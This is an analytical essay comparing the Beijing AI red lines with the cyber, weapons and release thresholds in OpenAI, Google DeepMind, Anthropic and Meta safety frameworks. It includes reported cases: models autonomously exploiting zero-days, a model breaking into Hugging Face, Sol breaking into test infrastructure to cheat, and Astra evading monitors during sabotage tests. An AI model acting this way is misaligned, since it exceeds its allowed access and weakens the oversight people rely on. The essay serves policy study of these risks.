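A model reaches OpenAI's High level for cybersecurity if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". For example, a ransomware gang, which locks up victims' files and demands payment, might have a list of a thousand possible victims but only two members who can break into a network. If a model could do those two members' job, it would remove that bottleneck, and the gang could attack far more of the victims on its list.

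OpenAI gives two examples of how a model might remove a bottleneck. It could automate whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets", or automate the discovery and exploitation of "operationally relevant vulnerabilities", presumably flaws that a real attacker could use. OpenAI introduces both examples with "including", so other ways seem to count too. A model might therefore reach the High threshold without being able to run an attack from start to finish.

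The danger OpenAI describes at this level is more attacks of existing kinds, which could upset the balance between attackers and defenders. This is the main danger missing from the red line.

A model reaches the Critical level if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that a model with access to software tools can, without human intervention, find zero-days "of all severity levels" in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and develop working exploits for them. The second is that a model can devise and carry out new strategies for attacking hardened targets from start to finish, "given only a high level desired goal".

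The first condition concerns developing exploits more than using them. A model could write exploits for dozens of well-protected systems and still be poor at the rest of an attack, such as moving through a network unnoticed or making money from stolen access. Such a model would count as Critical, but it might not be able to "execute" an attack in the sense of the red line.

The second condition is much closer to the red line, because the model has to carry out the attack itself. OpenAI also makes clear that a human may set the goal, which the Beijing signers left open. But OpenAI requires the target to be hardened and the strategy to be new, and the signers did not. Suppose a model gets into a well-protected insurance company by phoning an employee, posing as the IT department and asking for a password. That trick is decades old, so the attack does not meet the second condition. The model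 would still cross the red line if the attack caused serious losses and no person helped.

A Critical rating based on the second condition is therefore stronger evidence that a model crosses the red line than one based on the first. OpenAI required no particular loss for either condition, so a model can qualify as Critical through harmless tests.

OpenAI also watches for a separate ability, Long-range Autonomy. A model with this ability could carry out the long series of actions needed for a "High" threat, such as a cyberattack, "without being directed by a human". This matches the strictest meaning of "autonomously", in which nobody directs the AI. The definition also includes deceiving people when the plan requires it. But OpenAI made Long-range Autonomy a Research Category, so it has no High or Critical threshold of its own.

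### Google DeepMind's cyber uplift level

Google DeepMind has one cyber threshold, a critical capability level (CCL) called "Cyber uplift level 1". A model reaches it if it gives enough help with "high impact cyber attacks" to add expected harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. The help can come at any stage, from developing an attack to executing it.

Google DeepMind's cyber threshold, unlike its threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, does not mention "low to medium resourced actors". Help for a government's hackers therefore counts as much as help for a lone criminal. The company accepts that powerful states might want to steal such a model, but it expects automated defences and changes in people's behaviour to limit the damage. It is reasonable to distinguish cyberattacks from some biological weapons in this way, because a software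 company can send out a fix overnight and nobody can immunise a population that quickly. But many organisations install fixes late, and an attacker with a fast model can exploit the delay.

The words "high impact" could exclude much ordinary crime. A model that helped fraudsters empty a million small accounts might cause enormous total losses even if each attack was minor. Google DeepMind does not say whether it would judge the impact of each attack or of all of them together. It also has no Tracked Capability Level for cyber, though it says it may add more of these levels later.

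Google DeepMind's cyber CCL is a misuse threshold, and the company defines misuse as harm by "threat actors" who use a model, so the threshold does not cover an AI that attacks on its own initiative. That case comes under the company's rules on misalignment, where a model's behaviour departs from what people intend. The relevant level there concerns models that understand their situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that they might undermine human control. Hacking skill is neither required nor enough to reach that level.

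### Anthropic and the restriction of Mythos Preview

The current version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, 3.4, has no capability threshold for cyberattacks. Of its four thresholds, two concern chemical and biological weapons, one misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and one automated research. Anthropic reserves the policy for the most severe harms, such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems", and leaves legal definitions of catastrophe to separate documents.

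One of those documents is the Frontier Compliance Framework, which Anthropic wrote to comply with California's SB 53, in force since January 2026. In its announcement, Anthropic said the framework covers cyber offence, among other risks, and sorts models into capability tiers for each risk. Anthropic therefore grades hacking ability in the document it wrote for regulators, but the voluntary policy that sets out its own view of best practice has no threshold for it.

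This gap looks odd because Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a proposal for legislation, lists cyber as one of four kinds of catastrophic risk that the law should address. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the AI commentator thezvi (2026) called it "odd, even now" that the company's August 2026 assessment left cyber out of its core threats. He understood the argument that cyberattacks alone are not catastrophic enough, but thought Anthropic had to deal with them in practice.

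In February 2026, Anthropic finished an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and, for the first time, spent 24 hours checking a model's behaviour before giving it to staff for widespread use. It did this check outside its policy, to make sure that the model would not damage the company's own systems. Staff then found that the model could by itself discover and exploit zero-days in major operating systems and web browsers.

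Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model found thousands of serious flaws, nearly all of them without human guidance. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. An attacker could have used it to crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it. The model also combined several flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, into a method that would let an ordinary user take complete control of a machine.

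On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not make Mythos Preview generally available. It offered the model, for defensive security work only, to eleven partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. Anthropic reasoned that models with similar capabilities would soon spread, perhaps to people not committed to safety, and that defenders should have time to repair their software first.

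Anthropic wrote in a footnote to the system card that the decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". The company restricted a model over a danger for which its policy had no threshold. This can reassure people that Anthropic will act on a serious risk even when no rule requires it, but the policy would apparently have allowed a general release too, so a customer or government could not have relied on it to prevent one.

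In practice, the restriction was temporary. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 2 June, reported that about 50 initial partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws and that about 150 more organisations were being added. Later that month, Anthropic released a more capable model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 was available to everyone and had safeguards that blocked high-risk cyber tasks, while Claude Mythos 5 lacked those safeguards and was available only to a small number of trusted partners. In October, the company opened three levels of access for security professionals who qualified.

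Mythos Preview is a useful test of the definitions because it succeeded at some attacks and failed at others. In outside testing, it broke into a simulated corporate network, a task that would have taken an expert more than ten hours. The results indicated that it could attack at least small company networks with weak security from start to finish. But it failed in a simulation of industrial equipment, and it could not find a new way out of a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox (a sealed-off environment for running software safely).

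These results suggest that Mythos Preview had the ability that the Beijing signers wanted to rule out. Many small companies have weak security, and a ransomware attack can bankrupt one. The main doubts are whether bankrupting a small company counts as a "serious" loss and whether a model that succeeds in a simulation without active defenders would also succeed on real networks.

The model almost certainly met OpenAI's definition of High capability, since it automated the discovery and exploitation of flaws in widely used software. Its zero-days also brought it close to meeting the first condition for Critical, though it is debatable whether it had working exploits for enough hardened systems. Its failures are evidence that it did not meet the second condition. The model could therefore have crossed the red line without reaching Critical, OpenAI's highest level, mainly because the signers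 did not require a hardened target.

### How much harm is severe?

OpenAI uses two different sets of figures for severe harm, one in the Preparedness Framework and the other in the *Frontier Governance Framework*, its May 2026 document on legal requirements. The table compares both sets with the other definitions.

| Document | Harm to people | Financial harm |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing statement | No figure; harm "equivalent" to serious losses | "Serious", with no figure |
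| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Death or grave injury of thousands | Hundreds of billions of dollars |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | More than 50 deaths from a single incident | More than $1 billion from a single incident |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework | "Severe", with no figure | "Severe", with no figure |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | No figure | No figure |
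| Anthropic, Frontier Compliance Framework | More than 50 deaths from a single incident | $1 billion |

Of OpenAI's two financial figures, the one in the Preparedness Framework is more than a hundred times the one in the legal definition. Anthropic tentatively estimates that all cybercrime costs the world around $500 billion a year, and an AI would have to cause damage on roughly that scale to meet the Framework's definition. The worst single cyberattacks so far have cost billions, which is enough to meet the legal definition but far below the Framework's.

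OpenAI uses nearly the same descriptions of ability alongside both definitions of severe harm, even though the dollar figures are so different. The highest cyber tier in its governance framework repeats the two Critical conditions almost word for word, and the tier below it closely follows the wording of High. The figures help to explain why OpenAI tracks cyber capabilities at all, but its staff don't need to predict a loss of one billion or a hundred billion dollars to decide which level a model has reached.

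"Equivalent harm" could also mean two different things under these figures. Equating 50 deaths with $1 billion implies $20 million per death. The smallest numbers that roughly fit the Preparedness Framework, a thousand deaths or grave injuries and $100 billion, imply $100 million per person. An assessor comparing a hospital attack with a bank theft would get answers that differ by a factor of five, although the companies did not intend these ratios as prices for human life.

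The 50-death and $1 billion figures follow California's SB 53. The law's clause on cyberattacks is similar to the Beijing red line, since it covers attacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision. But the law adds a number, and $1 billion is a very high threshold for the red line's "serious financial losses". In ordinary English a loss of $10 million is serious, so an AI could cross the red line long before it posed a catastrophic risk under the law.

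### An AI that steals $50 million

Suppose a company leaves a model running to manage its spare cash. The model breaks into a payment processor and transfers $50 million to accounts it controls, without anyone telling it to steal or helping it.

This theft clearly breaches the red line, because the AI executed the attack alone and $50 million is a serious loss for almost any victim. Strictly speaking, the model crossed the line earlier, when it became able to commit the theft.

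OpenAI's classification would depend on how the model broke in, not on how much money it stole. If the processor had reasonably strong security and the model carried out the whole operation, the theft would be good evidence of High capability. If the processor had ignored a well-known flaw for two years, the model might not reach High. The model would be Critical only if it had used a new strategy against a hardened target, or if further tests showed that it could produce zero-day exploits for many critical systems.

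Under the governance framework, the theft counts as loss of control, a category that includes autonomous conduct that would be theft or extortion if a human did it. OpenAI's description of that category gives no minimum amount. But the sum is only a twentieth of the $1 billion in OpenAI's general definition of systemic risk. Twenty separate thefts of this size would not clearly qualify either, because the losses must come from a single incident.

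The theft falls outside Google DeepMind's cyber CCL because no threat actor used the model. If the model had hidden its activity well, it might have reached the company's level for stealth and situational awareness. If a criminal had ordered the same theft, the cyber CCL would apply, and Google DeepMind would have to estimate the harm from everyone who might give such an order.

The nearest threshold in Anthropic's main policy is the one for misaligned AI. It covers sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe substantially more likely, which stealing $50 million would not normally do. Anthropic's compliance framework covers cyber offence and loss of control, but the theft is well below its $1 billion figure. Because the framework's definition of catastrophic risk uses the phrase "including but not limited to", Anthropic could still treat the ability behind the theft as a catastrophic risk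 if it expected much larger thefts to follow.

### A gang that attacks ten times as often

Suppose a ransomware gang carries out 20 attacks a year, each costing the victim an average of $2 million. The gang starts using a model to search for weak networks, write malicious code and draft messages to victims. Its members still choose the targets, direct each break-in and negotiate the ransom. A year later, the gang is carrying out 200 attacks a year at the same average cost, so the annual damage rises from $40 million to $400 million.

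The additional $360 million is more than seven times what the AI in the first case stole, but the model does not cross the red line, because people execute the attacks. The model does complete separate tasks alone, such as writing a piece of code, but these should not count as acting "autonomously" under the red line, since none of them is itself a cyberattack that causes serious losses.

OpenAI's High level fits this case much better. The gang's skilled members could handle only 20 attacks a year, and the model removed that limit. OpenAI's governance framework includes the phrase "substantial capability uplift to small organizations", which describes the gang well. The model does not reach the Critical level, because it neither works alone nor does anything new.

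No single attack by the gang comes near $1 billion, and its annual total is far below hundreds of billions. The danger at OpenAI's High level comes from the number of people who could use the same model. If a thousand gangs made the same gains, the additional damage would be $360 billion a year. That estimate is probably too high, since the gangs would compete for victims and the victims would improve their defences. But it shows why a company with hundreds of millions of users might worry about an ability that seems modest when only one criminal uses it.

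Google DeepMind would have to make a similar calculation. The gang has clearly received uplift, but reaching the company's threshold also depends on whether the total expected harm is severe and whether $2 million ransomware attacks count as "high impact". Anthropic's main policy has no threshold for this case. Its compliance framework covers cyber offence, though the single-incident part of the framework's definition fits one huge attack better than 200 moderate ones.

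Real criminals already use AI much as the gang in the example does. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) describes misuse of the company's models by suspected state-sponsored groups, financially motivated criminals and politically motivated individuals. Anthropic tries to measure how much AI adds to the speed, scale and depth of their attacks. None of these measures appears in the red line. The company also sees more danger in attackers using AI throughout an operation, as the gang does, than in AI that develops exploits at scale.

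A government that adopted the Beijing wording as law would have little basis for acting against developers whose models people misuse in this way, unless it could show that a model had carried out some of the attacks without human help. This is a serious gap in the red line. The signers may have accepted it because they were more worried about losing control of AI than about crime, or because almost any capable programming assistant gives hackers some help, and a ban on all such help would also have banned many useful tools. They could have avoided that by prohibiting only a "substantial" increase in attackers' abilities, as they did for weapons.

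The gap may narrow as criminals automate more of their work. Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity and found that attackers were using AI in the later, more complex stages of their operations, and that the attacks were becoming more autonomous. Anthropic selected cases with enough detail to analyse, so they may not be typical of all attackers. But if the trend continues, a gang like the one in the example might eventually do nothing except name a victim and collect the ransom. Its model would then cross the red line, even if the gang attacked no more companies and each victim still lost $2 million.

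## What must happen when a model reaches the line?

The Beijing signers wanted nobody to develop or deploy an AI system that crosses a red line. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind expect to build models that reach their own capability thresholds, and they allow themselves to release these models if safeguards make the remaining risk low enough. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on this basis in September 2026. Whether that release crossed a red line depends largely on whether "AI system" means the model alone or the model with its safeguards.

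### What the signers asked for

IDAIS left enforcement mostly to governments. Each government would require developers to register models and training runs above a certain level of computing power or capability. Officials would then know which advanced models existed in their country and have "levers to stem distribution and operation of dangerous models". Regulators everywhere would adopt matching requirements, and access to global markets would depend on whether a country's rules passed an international audit.

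The auditors would therefore examine countries' regulations rather than individual models. The signers did not say who would lose market access after a failed audit, but presumably every developer based in the country that failed would, including the careful ones. Similarly, the United States aviation regulator assesses how well other countries supervise their airlines, and airlines from a country that fails can't start new routes to America. A rule like this gives companies a reason to want strict supervision at home.

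The signers also put the burden of proof on developers, who would have to "convincingly demonstrate" that their systems will not cross the lines. They suggested "rigorous empirical evaluations, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs", which differ enormously in strength. A model may fail to hack anything in a test only because the testers gave it poor tools, and OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do. Regulators might block every advanced model if they required mathematical proof, while accepting ordinary test results would change little about what companies already do.

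Timing is another difficulty, because a developer can't test a model that doesn't exist yet. It has to predict the model's abilities from earlier models or pause training to check. The signers did not say what a developer should do with a model that turns out to have crossed a line. The developer might have to delete the model, restrict access to it or train the ability out of it.

OpenAI has since moved some way towards the signers on the burden of proof. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any advanced training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Ideally these would be safety cases, which argue from evidence that the risks are acceptable, as in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls this an aspiration for now. Even a perfect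 safety case might show only that a dangerous ability was under control, whereas the signers wanted developers to show that no system would cross the line.

### OpenAI's halt at Critical

When OpenAI prepares a model for release, its staff run automated tests on a version that almost never refuses, because a determined attacker might get around refusals. They report the results to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders. The committee decides whether the model has reached High or Critical, or asks for deeper tests.

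If the model has reached a threshold, staff list the ways the planned release could lead to severe harm, choose safeguards against each and measure how well they work. They consider malicious users separately from a misaligned model that causes harm on its own. A second report describes the safeguards and the remaining risk. The committee then recommends release, asks for more evidence or proposes changes. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, and a committee of the board oversees it.

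At the High threshold, OpenAI requires safeguards to be ready before release, and security controls during development too. At the Critical threshold, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. For both biology and cybersecurity, OpenAI must "halt further development" at Critical until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

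This halt resembles a prohibition, but OpenAI can end it by writing the missing standard and applying it. The general test for safeguards is also loose, since they must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objected that this "doesn't really say anything", because the same rule would be adequate for any dangerous ability. I think the objection is fair. Staff set a target for how well each safeguard must work, but the framework gives no figure for how much risk may remain, so outsiders can't check whether OpenAI has met its standard.

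### Google DeepMind's acceptance decision

Google DeepMind sets "alert thresholds" to warn staff that a model may reach a critical capability level (CCL) before its next full assessment. When a model triggers one, staff work out how close it is to the CCL and draw up a response plan. Security measures make it harder to steal or alter the weights, and deployment measures such as refusal training, user verification and monitoring make misuse harder.

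Before Google DeepMind publicly releases a model that has reached a CCL, staff estimate the residual risk and write a safety case. An internal governance body then decides whether the risk is acceptable. It can consider how well the safeguards work, how many people will have access and how often people have attempted this kind of misuse. Google DeepMind says its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis" and that safeguards should balance safety with innovation. A red line, by contrast, would forbid any model that crosses it, however useful the model is.

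For the weapons and cyber CCLs, the company requires this decision only for external release. It can keep training the model and let staff use it if the weights are adequately secured, because it believes background checks and access restrictions deal with misuse by insiders. OpenAI's rules are stricter here because a Critical rating also affects development.

### Anthropic's plans and recommendations

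Since February 2026 Anthropic has listed, for each threshold, its own plans beside its recommendations for the whole industry.

For known chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic's own plans are close to what it recommends for every developer. It plans to maintain its existing protections, called ASL-3, which include classifiers, exemptions for vetted users, rewards for people who find weaknesses, and security for the model weights. It recommends that every developer make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic expects to meet this recommendation but does not guarantee that it will.

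The gap between what Anthropic plans and what it recommends is wider for new weapons. It plans to apply protections of at least the same strength to more kinds of use, and to advise policymakers on detecting and responding to the threats. But it recommends safeguards that even well-funded, well-staffed groups would be unlikely to defeat. These would probably include security that GovAI describes as protection against theft by state-level adversaries. Anthropic can therefore release a model that reaches this threshold without meeting its own recommendation, but it would have to explain in a Risk Report, which it publishes every three to six months, why the benefits justify the risks.

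GovAI's analysts at first worried mainly that Anthropic, having dropped its commitment to pause, was more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They later took a more positive view, partly because they thought honesty about constraints was better than a promise the company would not keep. Anthropic still says it would strongly consider a pause.

One of the arguments for the change also applies to the Beijing approach. Under its old policy, Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so could trigger very costly safeguards or a pause. A developer who could lose the whole model would have an even stronger incentive. The signers partly address this by putting the burden of proof on the developer, so that unclear evidence would count against it. But this works only if regulators can judge the evidence independently.

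### Meta's top level

The first version of Meta's Frontier AI Framework, from February 2025, came closer to a prohibition. Meta said it would not release a model at its High level and would stop developing one at its Critical level. However, a model counted as Critical only if it would uniquely enable a catastrophic scenario and Meta could not mitigate that risk in the planned deployment. Meta therefore considered safeguards before assigning the level, while OpenAI assigns the level first. A model with a dangerous ability and good enough safeguards could avoid Meta's ban, just as it can meet OpenAI's conditions for release.

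| Document and level | Condition for further development | Condition for public release | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing statement | Developer shows that no system will cross a red line | The same | Governments, under shared rules |
| OpenAI, High | Security controls | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" severe risk | OpenAI's leadership |
| OpenAI, Critical | A written Critical standard, and safeguards during development | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" severe risk | OpenAI's leadership |
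| Google DeepMind, weapons and cyber CCLs | Adequate security for the weights | Acceptable residual risk, with a safety case | An internal governance body |
| Anthropic, chemical and biological thresholds | A Risk Report that justifies continuing | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Meta, Critical (2025) | Mitigation that brings the model below Critical | Further mitigation, since Meta would not release at High either | Meta |

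### What if rivals are less careful?

All three companies let their response depend partly on what other developers do. OpenAI may lower its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer. OpenAI justified releasing Astra by citing the strength of its safeguards, not this clause.

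Google DeepMind considers rivals' models and security as an ordinary part of deciding whether residual risk is acceptable. If other public models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, it considers the risk added by its own release "likely low". It can also accept its own security as adequate if it matches the security other developers apply to similar models. It does not promise to announce when it has relied on such a comparison.

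Anthropic requires its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, to approve a Risk Report if a comparison with competitors plays a major role in the decision to proceed. It also promises that if it has a clear lead, or if all its close competitors have strong safeguards, it will delay a model until it can make a strong safety argument or match those competitors' safeguards. These promises cover only models that reach its threshold for automated research, so a model that reached only the weapons thresholds would not trigger them.

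This kind of reasoning can be correct for each company and still leave everyone in danger. Suppose the yearly chance of a catastrophic attack is 1 percent, and one company's poorly protected model raises it to 5 percent. A second company releases a similar model, which raises it to 5.5 percent. The second company can truthfully say that it added only half a percentage point, and that withdrawing its model alone would achieve little. If both withdrew their models, the chance would fall back to 1 percent.

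The Beijing signers included no exception for rivals and instead tried to bind every country at once, with market access as the incentive. OpenAI now says it will advocate for compatible international approaches to deciding "when and how development should slow or stop", which is a similar idea. But the signers did not explain what a careful developer should do before such an agreement exists, and the companies wrote their clauses for that situation.

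### The bare model or the safeguarded system?

Suppose a town bans any animal "able to kill a visitor", and the local zoo keeps a tiger behind thick glass. The tiger could kill a visitor if it got out, but it can't reach one. Whether the zoo has broken the rule depends on whether "able" means with the glass in place or without it.

The Beijing statement leaves the same question open. It uses "models" for what governments should register and "systems" for what the red lines restrict, which could mean that a system includes its safeguards. The signers also called for better "technical safety methods" to keep systems from crossing the lines, and safeguards are one such method. But the lines also cover undeployed systems, and many safeguards are added only at deployment. The signers also switched to "dangerous models" when they described what governments should be able to stop.

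The companies use both readings, at different stages. OpenAI tests something close to the bare model when it assigns a rating, then considers the safeguarded system when it decides on release, so it could call Astra both Critical and safe enough for the public. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* notes that the rating does not mean every user can get the model to attack hardened systems, since the standard release refuses advanced cyber tasks such as writing an exploit to demonstrate a flaw.

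### OpenAI's decisions on Astra

OpenAI made its main decisions on Astra within four weeks, shortly after another of its models had broken into Hugging Face.

| Date in 2026 | Decision |
|---|---|
| After the July intrusion | OpenAI pauses reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release |
| 7 August | It announces that it can't rule out Critical for Astra, and pauses Astra work that does not meet new security rules |
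| 18 August | It keeps its largest planned training run on hold while smaller runs continue |
| 28 August | It restarts a large training run that it had paused |
| 1 September | It rates Astra Critical for cybersecurity and judges the safeguards sufficient |
| 3 September | It releases Astra |

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) lists the measures of 7 August, including isolated test environments, restricted network access, stronger encryption of the weights and monitoring of all Astra's work as an agent. OpenAI built the monitoring system to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. If staff could not confirm within another 30 minutes that an alert about a serious security breach was false, they were expected to pause the activity. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring added roughly 20 percent to the computing cost of the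 work it covered.

Whether OpenAI followed its own halt rule is debatable. The rule calls for a halt until a Critical standard exists, but OpenAI stopped only some Astra work and continued the rest under stricter controls. The company could answer that it did not formally rate Astra Critical until 1 September, and that it had specified the necessary safeguards by then. But it wrote those requirements while already preparing the model for release. In 2025 it had said it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but it released Astra under the old version. OpenAI clearly slowed down at some disadvantage to itself, but nobody outside the company could compare its safeguards with a standard published in advance.

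On the bare-model reading, these safeguards came too late. If Astra's skill at finding and exploiting flaws amounts to an ability to execute serious attacks, the model crossed the cyberattack line as soon as training gave it that ability, before the announcement of 7 August. Neither a pause nor refusal training could undo this. OpenAI would have had to remove the ability itself, and releasing the model broke the ban on deploying such a system as well as the ban on developing one.

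On the safeguarded reading, the verdict depends on how well the protections work. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in a set of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI still can't rely on refusals alone. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 percent chance of success, someone who made ten would have a 59 percent chance of getting through at least once. The chance of a useful result is lower than this, because real attackers would also have to get past classifiers and OpenAI can restrict accounts that it considers risky.

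OpenAI also had to guard against Astra launching attacks that no user had encouraged. It gave models very hard hacking tasks and a chance to cheat by breaking into the surrounding infrastructure. Sol, without its production safeguards, tried this in 56 percent of the tests, while Astra never did. This is encouraging, but OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that not observing failures does not establish reliability in other settings. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reports that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol. When testers told Astra to evade the company's monitors during certain sabotage tasks, it sometimes succeeded.

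The safeguarded reading creates a further problem, because one model can be part of several systems. The public version of Astra refuses advanced hacking tasks, so it may well stay within the red line. Selected testers have access to a version that performs them. Its main protection against misuse is OpenAI's trust in those testers, which does not make the system less able to attack. OpenAI also has a "helpful-only" version for testing dangerous abilities without refusals hiding what the model can do. Even someone who accepts the safeguarded reading could therefore conclude that OpenAI has developed systems that cross the red line, but that the public version does not.

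The weapons line gives a similar result. OpenAI's High rating for biology and chemistry required safeguards before release but did not require a halt. If those safeguards reliably prevent users from getting dangerous help, the public system does not substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons. The helpful-only version might do so if someone outside the company obtained it.

### Stolen and openly released weights

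The best argument for a prohibition is that a model can't be stolen if nobody builds it. A thief who takes a model's weights can remove all its safeguards, and the company can't recall the copy. Google DeepMind acknowledges that releasing the weights carries the same danger.

The companies' security targets strengthen this argument. For its weapons and cyber CCLs, Google DeepMind recommends security designed mainly to stop insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. In May 2025, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders and insiders working for a state from the threats its ASL-3 security standard covers. A government could therefore plausibly steal a model that met either company's standard.

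Defenders of conditional release can reply that companies can strengthen their security, as OpenAI did for Astra, and that a government capable of such a theft can probably train a similar model itself before long. They can add that a prohibition would not stop a government that ignored it. This reply is reasonable if the thief is a powerful state that keeps the weights, but much weaker if the thief sells them or posts them online, because people who could never have trained such a model could then run it without safeguards.

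If a developer publishes a model's weights, attackers don't need to steal them. Google DeepMind allows publication, even for a model at a Critical Capability Level (CCL), if it judges that the benefits outweigh the risks. OpenAI would have to reassess a model before releasing its weights, and its framework calls for tests that include the further training an attacker might do. Someone who supports conditional release could still accept a ban on publishing the weights of models above a threshold, because the safeguards that justify releasing those models would no longer work once the weights were public.

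### What defenders need

The main argument for conditional release is that defenders need the same abilities as attackers. A security team has to find a flaw before it can fix it, and a working exploit shows that the flaw is serious. While testing Astra, OpenAI had the model write reports and patches for the flaws it found, and passed the findings to the software's maintainers. A ban on developing such a model would have left those flaws for someone else to find.

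OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes the present as a "defender's window", in which AI can give defenders a meaningful but possibly temporary advantage. If other developers will soon have similar models, a company that holds back might waste that advantage without preventing the danger.

Supporters of a prohibition can reply that this is an argument for giving the model to defenders, not to the public. Astra's release supports them, since OpenAI at first reserved the model's advanced cyber functions for selected testers and planned to widen access for defensive work later. OpenAI could have given those testers the model without a general release, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. The public release has other benefits, such as better help with programming and research, but these have to be weighed separately against the residual risk.

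The reply does not work for a strict prohibition, however, because on the bare-model reading a company could not develop such a model even for a small group of defenders. A government that wanted to permit this would have to write an exception into the red line and decide who counts as a defender, how securely defenders must keep the model, and who checks that they do. OpenAI currently makes those decisions itself for Astra.

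## How do testers judge whether a model helps with biological or chemical weapons?

Testers give models written questions about laboratory work, ask experts to rate a model's advice, and occasionally run trials in which beginners attempt harmless tasks with and without AI. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra High for biology and chemistry mainly because the model beat experts on written biology questions. The largest laboratory trial so far, which used models from 2025, found that AI did not clearly increase the number of beginners who finished the work. The High rating therefore reflects the possibility of real help to novices, which OpenAI could not rule out, rather than a measured effect.

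### From a test score to a novice's success

OpenAI assumes that a novice's main obstacles include troubleshooting and tacit knowledge, which is know-how that people pick up through practice and rarely write down. A baker who can feel that dough needs more water has tacit knowledge. OpenAI's tests for the High level check whether a model can answer questions that call for this kind of experience. But a high score shows that the model gives novices real help with a weapon only if several other things are also true:

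1. The score reflects what the model knows. It won't if the model saw the answers during training, or if it refused questions it could have answered.
2. A novice can get that knowledge out of the model. Experts write the test questions in technical language, while a novice may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong.
3. The novice can carry out the advice. Someone can follow correct instructions for sterile work and still contaminate every sample.
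4. Success at a harmless task carries over to a dangerous one, which may need materials that are hard to get and many steps that all have to work.
5. The novice would have failed without the model. Otherwise the model has provided no uplift.

A low score is more informative than a high one, because a model that can't answer troubleshooting questions probably won't help a novice much, while one that answers them well may still fail to help for any of these reasons. A METR post (2026) by a researcher who helped run the laboratory trial points out that companies could use such tests to rule out danger only while models did worse than experts. Models now do better than experts on most of them.

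### Astra's scores

OpenAI ran four tests on Astra for the High level. For each test, it set an indicative threshold, the score it treats as a sign that the model may have reached that level.

The virology test has 322 questions, which virologists wrote and reviewed for SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks. Each question describes a laboratory problem, sometimes with a picture, and lists four to ten statements. The model gets credit only if it picks every true statement and no false one, so guessing rarely works. The 36 expert virologists who took the test scored 22.1 percent on average. OpenAI set its threshold at 31 percent, a score that about four in five of the experts did not beat. Astra scored 55.8 percent, or 63.1 percent if its refusals count as successes.

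Another test uses 108 questions about published laboratory procedures. The testers put a serious error into each procedure and described what went wrong as a result, and the model has to explain in its own words how to fix it. OpenAI gave the same questions to 19 scientists with doctorates and more than a year of laboratory experience. The threshold is again the 80th percentile of their scores, which was 54 percent. Astra fell short of it, scoring 41.4 percent, or 45.4 percent with refusals counted as successes.

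| Test for the High level | Threshold | Astra, refusals counted as failures | Astra, refusals counted as successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published procedures | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge, multiple choice | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished procedures | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra exceeded three of the four thresholds once OpenAI counted refusals as successes. The company decided to treat the model as High as a precaution, and said further laboratory trials might change this decision. OpenAI had made a similar decision about an earlier product, ChatGPT agent, without definitive evidence that the agent could meaningfully help a novice.

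The two tests about errors in procedures show how much a model's result depends on which experts take the test. Astra's unadjusted scores were fairly close, at 41 and 48 percent, but it failed the test on published procedures and passed the one on unpublished procedures, because the experts found the unpublished ones much harder. Only 12 experts took the test on unpublished procedures, so roughly the third-best of them determined the threshold, and 12 other experts might have set a noticeably different one.

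OpenAI also thinks that the tests of tacit knowledge and unpublished procedures may be saturated, meaning that they can no longer distinguish better models from worse ones, and it is considering retiring both. Calling the test of unpublished procedures saturated is a little odd, because Astra got fewer than half of the answers right. Perhaps scores have stopped rising because the remaining questions have disputable answers.

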